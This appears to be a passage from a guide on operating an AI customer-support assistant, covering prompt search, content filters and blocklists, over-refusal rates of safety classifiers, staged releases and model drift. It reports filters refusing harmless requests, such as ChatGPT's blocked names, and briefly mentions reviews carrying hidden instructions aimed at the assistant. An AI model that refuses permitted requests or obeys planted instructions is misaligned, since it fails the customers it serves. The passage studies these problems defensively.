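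A language model first writes a group of prompts from LinkedIn's business rules. The program scores each prompt on a set of test cases and keeps the best. It replaces the rest by repeatedly combining instructions from two of the prompts it kept (crossover) and changing the result further (mutation). It then scores the new group and repeats the process. A prompt that breaks a business rule scores zero or is discarded, however accurate it is. Unlike GEPA, the published algorithm guides its search using only scores and does not diagnose individual mistakes.

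LinkedIn tested this on the simple decision of whether the assistant should search its help articles or send the customer to a human consultant. Over two rounds, the prompts' average accuracy rose from 62.6% to 68.0%, and the best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3%. The best prompt did not improve when LinkedIn switched off either crossover or mutation.

The best prompt's score rose from 20 correct answers to 22 on a test set of only 30 examples. A prompt that is right two-thirds of the time has about a 29% chance of getting at least 22 out of 30. The search also picked the highest-scoring prompt from a group, using the same examples that it used to report the result. The experiment therefore cannot establish that the best prompt improved, or that the search needs both crossover and mutation.

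Another offline test used 100 support conversations and a GPT-4.1 judge. The share of answers with unsupported claims was 5.3% for a basic assistant that searches help articles and under 0.1% for LinkedIn's full system. The judge matched human labels only 87% of the time, which is too imprecise to establish a rate below one in a thousand.

The live test is much stronger evidence. For two weeks, LinkedIn randomly assigned half of its users to the new system and half to the old assistant, which had a handwritten prompt and a fixed search procedure.

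| Measure | Old assistant | New system | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% | +9.0 points (8.4 to 9.6) |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% | +4.8 points (3.8 to 5.7) |
| Requests sent to the right human team | 38.2% | 68.8% | +30.6 points (23.6 to 37.6) |

LinkedIn planned a four-week test but stopped it early, using a statistical correction to account for checking the results along the way. Customer satisfaction, thumbs ratings and response times did not get worse. The third result is less direct than it appears, because it comes from 356 decisions per version on a fixed set of labelled cases.

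Wang and colleagues do not discuss an imbalance in the first result, which covers 35,867 users of the old assistant and 34,334 of the new system. An even random split would almost never produce a gap that large. The new system may have changed which conversations counted as product questions, in which case the two groups are not fully comparable. Its users also had more conversations each, 1.33 compared with 1.20. The share of conversations not resolved automatically fell by about 14%, but the number per user fell by only about 4%, possibly because some customers had to come back. The gain for cancellations is smaller but more trustworthy, because the two groups were nearly equal in size and had similar numbers of conversations per user.

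Even the cancellation result doesn't show that the prompt search worked. The new system combined evolved prompts, a model that decides when to search, and continual changes guided by automatic grading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot separate the effects of these three parts. Any one of them could have produced most of the gain, and the evolved prompts might have contributed nothing. LinkedIn could measure the prompts' contribution by giving a third group of users the new system with the old handwritten prompt.

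## Blocklists and filters

Even with a good prompt, the assistant will sometimes write things the shop can't allow, and customers will send details it shouldn't keep. A filter can catch some of this. Many filters use a blocklist of words, patterns or topics that the assistant must not receive or produce. Others use a classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text. All filters also block some harmless conversations, and because the shop has so many of these, a filter can easily block more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

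### Where filters sit and what they can do

Microsoft Foundry, a service for building AI applications, can check text at four points. Microsoft calls them user input, tool call, tool response and output. Here is how the shop might use them:

| Position | Problem | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | A customer types a card security code | Redact the code |
| Retrieved text or tool result | A product review contains an instruction aimed at the assistant | Leave out the review |
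| Tool call | The assistant copies a remark about an illness into the courier's delivery note | Block the call |
| Answer | The assistant promises delivery by Friday | Replace the answer or hand off to a person |

Cloud services offer only some of these actions. *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists three: block a text and show a prepared message, mask personal details with tags such as {NAME}, or only record what the filter found. Microsoft's filters either block a text or just label it. Neither set of options includes a handoff to a human agent, so the shop's own software has to detect the block and start one. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* offers a fixed reply, a generated reply, or a transfer to another AI agent.

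The same filter action can help at one point in a system and do harm at another. In a demonstration, AWS masked a hotel guest's name, email address and booking number. This masking would suit a transcript stored for review, but an assistant that received only the masked version could not find the booking.

Blocking a text doesn't always keep it out of storage either. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content still appears as plain text in the service's logs if the deployer has turned them on. The shop would have to remove card security codes before sending the message to AWS.

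Filters also slow the assistant down. Microsoft estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds for each position, so checking all four in turn would add 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

### Exact words and patterns

The simplest filter matches exact words. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that holds up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each. The deployer can apply each entry to customers' messages, to answers, or to both, so the shop could stop its assistant from naming a competitor while still letting customers name one. AWS also maintains a list of swear words. Microsoft's blocklists are still in preview and work only with OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud.

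A pattern describes the shape of a text instead of its exact characters, so "16 digits in a row" finds card numbers that nobody could list in advance. But patterns can also match text they shouldn't. The shop's order numbers have five digits, as do US postal codes, so a pattern that masks order numbers would also mask part of a customer's address. Names have no fixed shape, so AWS uses a trained model to find them.

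Word lists can block innocent text and miss text they should catch. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains a listed four-letter string. A shop with a similar filter might block every question about cocktail shakers. Matching only whole words would prevent these errors. On the chatbot platform described in *Denied words*, for example, the entry "crypto" matches "CRYPTO!" but not "cryptography". However, a whole-word entry can still stop a customer named Dick, and an entry for "guarantee" would miss "guaranteed".

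Word lists also miss the same meaning in other words, spellings or languages. If the shop bans "guarantee" and "promise" to prevent false delivery promises, the filter would still allow "it'll definitely be there on Friday" and the Spanish "llegará el viernes sin falta", but block "I can't promise Friday". Adding more words would catch more promises but also block more good answers. Someone who wants to get past the list can keep rewording, so the shop shouldn't rely on a word list to protect money.

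### The names ChatGPT wouldn't say

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT wouldn't write the name "David Mayer". It gave the error "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that users then had to open a new chat to continue.

*3rd December 2024* (Willison, 2024) lists six such names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Many belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who settled with OpenAI out of court after ChatGPT invented lurid stories about him. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly had no trouble with the names, which suggests that the block was in the ChatGPT app and not in the model.

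According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the cause was a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output whatever the context. 404 Media found that even mentioning a blocked name in the middle of a conversation triggered the filter, and that nobody could tell which David Mayer it was meant for. The error message gave no reason, and users came up with conspiracy theories to explain it. OpenAI soon unblocked David Mayer, but MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's ChatGPT patches issue that mistakenly censors "David Mayer" name* reported that the cause was still unclear.

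A block like this stops a model from inventing crimes about a particular person, but it also affects everyone else with the same name. If the shop blocked the name of a fraudster called Daniel Reyes, Ana couldn't ask about the kettle bought by her brother, who is also called Daniel Reyes. The shop should block the fraudster's account instead.

### Topics, classifiers and checks against documents

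Filters that match meaning avoid some of these mistakes. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* describes a filter for which the deployer gives each forbidden topic a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. A bank might use it to forbid investment advice. One set of filters can hold up to 30 topics.

The shop might forbid "instructions for opening, repairing or rewiring electrical appliances", because bad advice about a scorched cord could hurt someone, but still want the assistant to explain how to reset a kettle's base. An instruction in the system prompt could state that exception. AWS advises against writing exceptions into a topic's definition, so the shop would need to word the topic narrowly. AWS also uses one message for all blocked questions in a set of filters, so a customer with a scorched cord would get the same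 reply as one who swore. The shop's own software would have to handle the block in order to tell the first customer to unplug the kettle.

Trained classifiers cover broad kinds of harm that the provider has defined. AWS's classifiers cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to override the assistant's instructions. Microsoft's cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with separate detectors for attacks by users and for hidden instructions in documents.

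"High" is the strictest content filter setting at AWS but the most lenient active one at Microsoft. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a classifier that rates its confidence that a text is harmful, and the "high" setting blocks even texts with a low confidence rating. Microsoft's filter rates how severe the content is, and its "high" setting flags only the most severe, although Microsoft's own table labels that setting "most restrictive". A shop should try each setting on a few examples before relying on its name.

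With either service, the deployer chooses among a few preset levels. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a set of tests for filters, had to compare simple verdicts because services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's didn't expose a numerical score. Without a score, the deployer can't choose a cut-off between two levels.

The last kind of filter checks whether company documents support an answer. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that scores each answer separately on whether the source supports it and whether it addresses the question. If the deployer sets both thresholds at 0.7, the filter blocks any answer that scores lower on either. In one of AWS's examples, an assistant gives 23.99% as a bank's transaction charge. The answer is unsupported because the bank's documents give that figure as the charge for late credit-card payments.

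This check could catch an invented policy like the one Cursor's support bot gave customers, but it doesn't verify the source. If an outdated page gives a 14-day return period, an answer that repeats the error will pass. The filter may also flag "your kettle arrived on October 3" as invented unless the shop includes the order data in the source.

In AWS's version, the other filters skip text by default if the deployer has marked it only as source material or as the customer's question. A review with a hidden instruction could therefore pass unchecked unless the shop marks it for both kinds of check. The basic version supports only English, French and Spanish, so the shop would need the newer version for its Chinese-speaking customers. If the assistant displays its answer as it writes, the customer may read an irrelevant reply before the filter flags it. Microsoft has a similar check, but it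 doesn't support agents yet.

### Why most flagged conversations are harmless

Suppose 0.1% of the shop's 200,000 monthly conversations are harmful. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 197,802 | 199,800 |
| Total | 2,188 | 197,812 | 200,000 |

Only 190 of the 2,188 flagged conversations, about 9%, are harmful. When harm is this rare, a flag's usefulness depends mainly on how many harmless conversations the filter flags. Catching 99% of the harmful conversations would leave the harmful share of flagged conversations at 9%. Flagging 0.1% of harmless conversations instead of 1% would raise it to 49%.

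Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If the shop loses $2 for every customer the filter wrongly stops, the filter costs about $4,000 a month, or $21 for each harmful conversation it catches. Spending $21 makes sense to prevent an undeserved $50 refund, but not to prevent a mild insult.

The calculation treats each conversation as one check, but filters usually check every message. If each conversation has six customer messages, and each message has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter will stop 5.9% of harmless conversations, or nearly 11,700 a month. Real false alarms tend to cluster in particular conversations, so the true figure would probably be lower. A shop still needs to know whether a published rate refers to messages or conversations.

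A second check can remove many false alarms. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a fast filter that reads all traffic and passes only what it flags to a slower, more careful model. On answers to ordinary requests, the second model cut the share blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%. It can't catch harmful text that the first filter missed. The fast filter reads the main model's internal calculations, which a deployer that rents its model can't do. The shop could still use the same two-step arrangement with other filters.

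### Measured error rates

When an assistant or filter refuses a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. Two test sets from 2024, XSTest and OR-Bench, made it common to measure over-refusal using innocent prompts that look dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Newer studies still use both sets. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a filter called Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

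*PGuard* also measured five existing filters that a deployer could run separately from its main model. The table gives the share of supposedly harmless prompts that each one stopped:

| Filter | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.62% | 5.5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.55% | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.24% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 10.5% | 4.5% | 0.39% | 10.0% |
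| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.43% | 13.0% |

WildGuard did best on XSTest and nearly worst on OR-Bench, while YuFeng-XGuard did far better on OR-Bench than on XSTest, so the shop can't pick a filter from either test alone. The WildChat rates are probably too high for a shop, because WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT. People asked for plenty of sexual and violent material in them, and some of those blocks may have been correct. The Alpaca rates are probably too low, because Alpaca consists of plain, machine-written instructions, and real customers are angrier and less tidy. A customer who writes that the kettle exploded and "there was blood everywhere" urgently needs a person, but a violence filter might stop the message.

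Averages over many test sets can hide this difference. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports average false-alarm rates below 1.5% for its filter, HERALD, but those averages include mathematics and coding questions, on which HERALD raised no false alarms. On Alpaca, its false-alarm rate was between 2.9% and 6.1%, depending on the underlying model.

Miss rates vary just as much. *PGuard* reports F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, but a filter with an F1 score of F must catch at least F / (2 − F) of the harmful requests. By this formula, each of the five filters missed at most 1% of one set of attacks. On another set, the upper limit on misses ranged from 11% for YuFeng-XGuard to 35% for WildGuard.

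A filter's accuracy can also depend on the customer's language. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen had nearly equal average F1 scores on the main text tests (0.810 and 0.814), but on prompts in 12 languages WildGuard scored 0.589 and Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 0.877. A shop that tested only in English could easily miss this difference and choose the wrong filter.

Some filters lean heavily towards blocking. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 had much higher false-alarm rates than miss rates.

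For commercial services, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, measured how well five of them detected hate speech. One of their test sets contains mostly open abuse, and another contains social-media posts that rely on stereotypes and hints:

| Service | Open abuse: false alarms | Open abuse: missed | Hints: false alarms | Hints: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
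| Perspective (Google) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

Every service missed more hate when it was indirect. The services also relied too much on words for groups of people. On one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's Natural Language service labelled 385 as toxic. A filter that does this might block a customer who asks whether a kettle suits a Jewish household's Passover kitchen. Hartmann and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, so the services may have improved since. Half of the test texts were also hateful. Much less of the shop's traffic would be, so the ratio of false alarms to correct flags would be far higher there.

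### Keeping a blocklist in order

Like a line in a prompt, a blocklist entry can outlast anyone's memory of why it is there. The shop can let any support agent propose an entry but should make one person responsible for approving it. Cloud services support this by restricting who can edit filters. Microsoft, for example, requires an account-owner role. Each entry also needs a written reason and an expiry date:

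| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Listed text | "QuickBoil 2" |
| Position and action | In answers; replace the answer with the recall notice |
| Reason | Safety recall on November 9; the assistant was still recommending this kettle |
| Proposed and approved by | A support agent; the support manager |
| Expiry date | February 9, unless the manager renews it |
| Test cases | A customer who wants a kettle recommendation; a customer who owns a QuickBoil 2 and wants to return it |

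The second test case matters because the people most likely to get an answer naming the kettle already own one. If the filter showed them "I can't discuss that", it would hide the recall from the customers who most need to hear about it. Before an urgent entry goes live, staff can find such problems by searching last month's answers for the listed words.

If a new entry isn't urgent, the shop can first run it in log-only mode, in which the filter records matches but blocks nothing. AWS's detect mode does this and lets the deployer compare several settings on real traffic. Microsoft's label-only option works for models but not for agents, so a shop with a Foundry agent would have to run the trial on a separate copy. Microsoft generally advises starting with strict settings and relaxing them later. That makes sense for serious harms, but strict filtering of a competitor's name would annoy customers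 for little benefit. As with any targeted review, staff must also read some of the conversations the filter didn't match. The finished filter then goes through the same release tests as a new prompt.

Customers need a way to appeal a block. When an automatic check stops a request, the assistant should say so and let the customer reach a person in one step. The human agent can then help the customer and mark the block as right or wrong. If a blocklist entry stops 40 harmless messages and no harmful ones in a month, its owner should narrow it or remove it. The shop can't fix a provider's classifier this way. Microsoft advises deployers with persistent false alarms to try another severity setting and then contact Microsoft support.

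An entry should stop working on its expiry date unless someone renews it. The shop should keep the record and the test cases in case the same problem returns. It should also check the whole configuration after each change. An update to AWS's document check replaces all of its settings, so an engineer who changes a threshold without specifying the version will switch the check back to the basic version, which doesn't support Chinese, the language some of the shop's customers speak.

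## Testing and releasing a change

A change to a prompt, filter or tool can break conversations that used to go well, so the shop should release it in stages. Take the rewritten delivery-date rule, which tells the assistant to give the courier's estimates as estimates and allows it to state the dates of past deliveries. Before every customer gets it, the new prompt goes through these stages:

| Stage | What the shop runs | What it looks for |
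|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | Old and new prompts on the same 300 cases | Cases that used to pass and now fail |
| Held-out set | Both prompts on cases their author has never seen | Gains that disappear on new cases |
| Silent run | The new prompt on copies of customers' messages | Problems with real wording |
| Small release | The new prompt for 5% of customers | More failures, handoffs or repeat contacts |
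| Full release | The new prompt for 25% of customers, then all | Rarer problems and late complaints |

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

The old prompt passes 270 of the 300 stored cases and the new one passes 277, so the pass rate rises from 90% to 92.3%. The new prompt has fixed 12 cases and broken 5:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 265 | 5 |
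| Old prompt fails | 12 | 18 |

Only the 17 changed cases help to decide which prompt is better. An exact sign test asks how often a split this uneven would occur if each changed case were equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. The chance of five or fewer breaks among 17 is:

[C(17, 0) + C(17, 1) + … + C(17, 5)] / 2¹⁷ = 9,402 / 131,072 = 0.072

Doubling this, to count equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives p ≈ 0.14. If the prompt made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. With five breaks, the shop would need at least 15 fixes to get p below 0.05.

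The number of unchanged cases doesn't affect the test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 cases (p ≈ 0.04), which is stronger evidence than the shop has from 300 cases. With so few changed cases, the shop should also avoid the common chi-squared approximation, which would lower its p-value from 0.14 to 0.09.

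The sign test gives fixes and breaks equal weight, but their consequences may be very different. If one of the five broken cases now ends in an $80 refund without approval, 12 better answers about courier estimates don't make up for it. A broken case may also represent far more conversations than a fixed one, because the stored set doesn't match the shop's traffic. The p-value describes only the balance between fixes and breaks, so it gives no reason to dismiss the five breaks as chance.

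The shop can check that by running each of the 17 cases ten more times with both prompts. A case that passes 90% of the time will give different results in two runs 18% of the time, even if the prompt hasn't changed. If a case passes ten times with the old prompt and twice with the new one, the new prompt broke it. Some of the 12 fixes may also be luck.

A change often causes real regressions even when the average score improves. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) ran 900 public test items 50 times each on successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In all nine comparisons, some items reliably improved and others reliably got worse. Where the total score rose, up to 8.3% of the items reliably got worse.

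Prompt edits can do more damage. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested general-purpose rules on two small open models. With Qwen 2.5, adding the rules to the user's message cut passes from 26 to 9 out of 30 on questions that the model had to answer from documents, with citations. Stricter instructions about output format, however, helped both models extract data. A team that tested only the task it meant to improve would have missed the damage to other tasks.

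Suppose three of the shop's five breaks occur because the assistant now applies "give estimates as estimates" to the return deadline. It tells Ana Reyes, for example, that her return period ended "around November 2". The author adds to the prompt that return deadlines are exact, then reruns all 300 cases.

Each such repair fits the prompt more closely to the stored cases, so the shop also needs a held-out set that the prompt's author doesn't see while editing. If the new prompt does better on the stored cases but worse on, say, 100 held-out ones, the author has probably fitted it too closely to the stored cases. Once the author has read the held-out failures and changed the prompt to fix them, those cases become ordinary stored cases, and the shop needs new held-out ones for the next release.

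Some teams use an automated check, called a quality gate, to determine whether a version may proceed. The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) approved 36 of 38 evaluation runs over four weeks, and no approved version failed a later run. But the same gate also checked the later runs, so it would have missed the same kinds of problems it missed the first time.

### Replaying a recorded failure

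If the change is in the code, the shop can test it against a recording of the conversation that went wrong. Suppose the assistant refunds $48,213 on order 48213 because the model put the order number in the amount field, and an engineer adds a limit to the refund tool. Running the conversation through the model again may not test the limit, since the model may not repeat its mistake.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool from Microsoft for this problem. It records the input and output each time an assistant calls the model, calls a tool or decides where to send a request. In a later replay, the developer chooses which of these steps run again and which return their recorded output. For the refund, the best choice would be:

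| Step | In the replay |
|---|---|
| Model reads the complaint and requests $48,213 | Returns the recorded request |
| Refund tool handles the request | Runs again with the new code |
| Model writes the reply | Runs again with the tool's new result |

The replay has to run the refund tool, because a recorded result would show the same bad refund whether or not the engineer had fixed anything. The test passes if the tool rejects the refund. The tool should run on a test copy of the payment system, because otherwise a failed test could pay out the money.

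Chronicle stops with an error if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than it did originally, but it can miss a change in the order of steps. It also can't control a source of randomness that the developer forgot to mark for recording.

Chawla and Koul tried replay tests on six recorded failures, including a refund the size of an order number, an invoice in the wrong currency and a deleted production file. In all six cases, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired version and a harmless edit. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing one comparison with another. The replay tests caught 51 of these changes, while tests that took every step from the record caught none.

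Of the 141 changes that the tests missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 altered only details that the tests did not check, such as a status label. None allowed the recorded failure to happen again. But each recording tests only one input. A change to the limit might still block $48,213 but let $51 through, so the engineer also needs ordinary tests with amounts on either side of $50.

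The benchmark shows that the mechanism works, but not how many real faults it would catch. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, and they used a simulated model that always gave the same output, whereas a real model's output would vary. This variation matters most for a prompt change, because the recorded replies came from the old prompt, so the model has to run again. The shop can still hold the tool results fixed, but it needs to run the model several times.

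### Running silently on real messages

In a shadow deployment, the shop's software sends copies of some customers' messages to the new version and stores its replies. Customers see only the old version's replies.

Silent runs can reveal problems that stored cases miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), 40% of the regressions detected appeared only in silent runs. The experiments used agents that control physical devices, where timing causes many faults, so the share may well be different for a support assistant.

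A silent run can test the new version only one reply at a time, because the customer sees and responds to the old version's replies. If the new version requests an order number, the customer won't see the request or answer it. The new version also mustn't issue refunds, or some customers would be refunded twice. The shop can let it look up orders but should record any changes it requests without making them.

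Staff can use those recorded requests to choose which conversations to read. If the two versions request different actions in 40 of 2,000 conversations, staff can read all 40 in an afternoon.

### What a small release can detect

After the silent run, the shop gives the new prompt to 5% of its customers. It should assign customers at random and keep each one on the same version, so that repeat contacts count against the version that caused them. At 200,000 conversations a month, 5% is about 333 conversations a day. If the new prompt led to a wrongful $38 refund in 2% of conversations, the shop would lose about $250 a day, compared with about $5,000 if every customer had the new prompt.

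How soon the shop notices a problem depends on how common it is. Suppose the shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The number of conversations it needs with the new version is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/19] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the two error rates, and the 19 from the old version having 19 times as much traffic.

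| Rise in failure rate | Conversations needed | Time at 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 3% to 6% | 500 | 1.5 days |
| 3% to 4% | 3,100 | 9 days |
| 3% to 4%, measured by an imperfect judge | 10,800 | 32 days |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 16,100 | 48 days |

The third row uses the earlier example judge, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Its mistakes more than triple the number of conversations the shop needs. The other rows assume perfect grading, which is realistic only for failures that code can count.

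A two-day release would therefore catch a doubling of common failures but little else. If the shop released the change to 25% of its traffic, it could detect the rise from 3% to 4% in just over two days, but any new fault would reach five times as many customers a day. Nubank's 1% share would expose the fewest customers but take the longest to reveal a problem. Some failures take weeks to surface however large the share is, such as a promise about a return that the customer hasn't sent yet.

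The shop should compare the two groups over the same days. If it compared the new prompt with last month's figures, it could mistake a wave of Christmas gift returns for a fault in the prompt. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that conditions can also be changing during the comparison period. Even the result of a fair comparison from a quiet November week may not hold in January.

The shop should also write down beforehand what will stop the release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for limited releases of clinical and research software. For the shop, one leaked card detail or one refund above the limit should be enough to stop it. For ordinary failure rates, checking every day and acting on the first p-value below 0.05 would cause many false alarms, which is why LinkedIn needed a statistical correction when it stopped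 its A/B test early. An unnecessary rollback does the shop little harm, though, so it can be quicker to stop a release than to widen it. Keeta also has a person approve each promotion.

Rolling back should restore everything that changed together. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration as one unit. If the shop released its new prompt with a new refund tool and then restores only the old prompt, that prompt may lack instructions for handling the new tool's error messages. Storing prompts separately from the program, as the system in *AURA* (2026) does, lets staff restore a prompt without releasing the software again.

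Rolling back a prompt doesn't undo refunds or promises the assistant has already made. The company has to find the affected customers, which it can do only if each conversation's trace records the prompt version used.

### Three overlapping changes at Anthropic

Anthropic released three changes to its coding assistant, Claude Code, in March and April 2026 that made it worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes in unusual detail how the changes got through testing.

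| Change | Released | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | Reversed April 7 | Users found it less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | Fixed April 10 | It became forgetful and repetitive |
| Limits on the length of its messages | April 16 | Reversed April 20 | Worse code |

The first change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting from high to medium, because at the high setting it sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that the medium setting was slightly less intelligent but much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many complained. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". More testing might not have helped, because Anthropic had already measured the loss in intelligence but misjudged how much users would mind it.

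The second change contained a bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so it had less and less memory of why it had done things. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

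The third change is closest to one a shop might make. The new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with the model on April 16.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 20, four days after its release. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but that is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop. Anthropic says the line lowered performance in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might not have been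 enough.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. Anthropic says users who sent specific examples made the fixes possible.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keeps testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools for reviewing prompt changes and limits model-specific instructions to their intended models. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will get a longer trial period and a gradual release.

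Claude Code is a coding product whose tasks can run for hours, so a shop shouldn't assume that a length limit would do its assistant the same harm. But an instruction about style can still affect whether answers are correct, and a customer who needs six steps to reset a kettle may get only four. The shop's test set could easily miss a 3% drop, which is nine cases out of 300. If the change fixes 5 cases and breaks 14, for example, p ≈ 0.06. The shop would do better to read the 14 broken cases than to wait for a significant result.

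If the shop changed its prompt, filter and help pages in the same week, it would struggle to tell which change had caused a rise in complaints.

### Changes the shop did not make

A model provider can also change how an assistant behaves. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried to detect such changes by running 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models. The prompts covered logins, data checks, and output in fixed formats such as JSON. The researchers ran each prompt three to five times through Claude's website and graded the results partly by hand.

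Output in fixed formats varied most between models. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. The researchers thought Anthropic might have made an unannounced change, but ordinary randomness could equally explain the difference, since their repeated runs also varied and the website gave no exact version. The study doesn't report failure rates, so it can't show how often updates cause failures.

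It proposes grouping test cases by risk and setting a separate threshold for each group. The shop could require the assistant to pass at least 95% of tests on product questions but never approve a refund above the limit. Separate thresholds would keep a dangerous failure from going unnoticed when the average score improves.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, offer firmer evidence that models change under the same name. They looked for prompts for which a model was almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. After even a tiny change to the model, it usually starts with the same one every time. They sent such prompts daily to 53 mostly inexpensive services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched an announcement by the hosting company Together AI that it had redirected a model's name to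 an entirely different model.

Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year per service. They don't show whether a change matters to customers, so after an alarm the shop should rerun its own test cases. The method also requires the lowest randomness setting, which Anthropic's newer models no longer accept.

A team can prevent some unexpected model changes by pinning, which means requesting a model by a dated version instead of a general name. On November 24, 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced that the name "chat-latest" now pointed to a newer model, and recommended other models for production use.

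But pinning a version doesn't stop the provider from changing the systems that run the model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request to six OpenAI model names thousands of times over two months. Each reply included a code identifying the provider's setup. Each of the four dated versions returned between 37 and 163 different codes. Many of these differences may be harmless, such as a change of hardware, and the study didn't test whether the answers got worse.

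According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, server faults degraded several Claude models in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

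The shop should therefore rerun a core set of cases every day, even when it has changed nothing. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a team that does this with its own assistant. A drop in results on a day without a release suggests that the provider changed something, or that somebody changed a document or tool without telling anyone.

Pinning also ends when the provider retires the version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, although it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days' notice, after which requests fail. Microsoft says the shop can set an OpenAI model deployment on its Azure cloud to update whenever the default version changes, update only when its version retires, or stop working at retirement. The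 second option avoids an outage, but customers may get a model that the shop has never tested.

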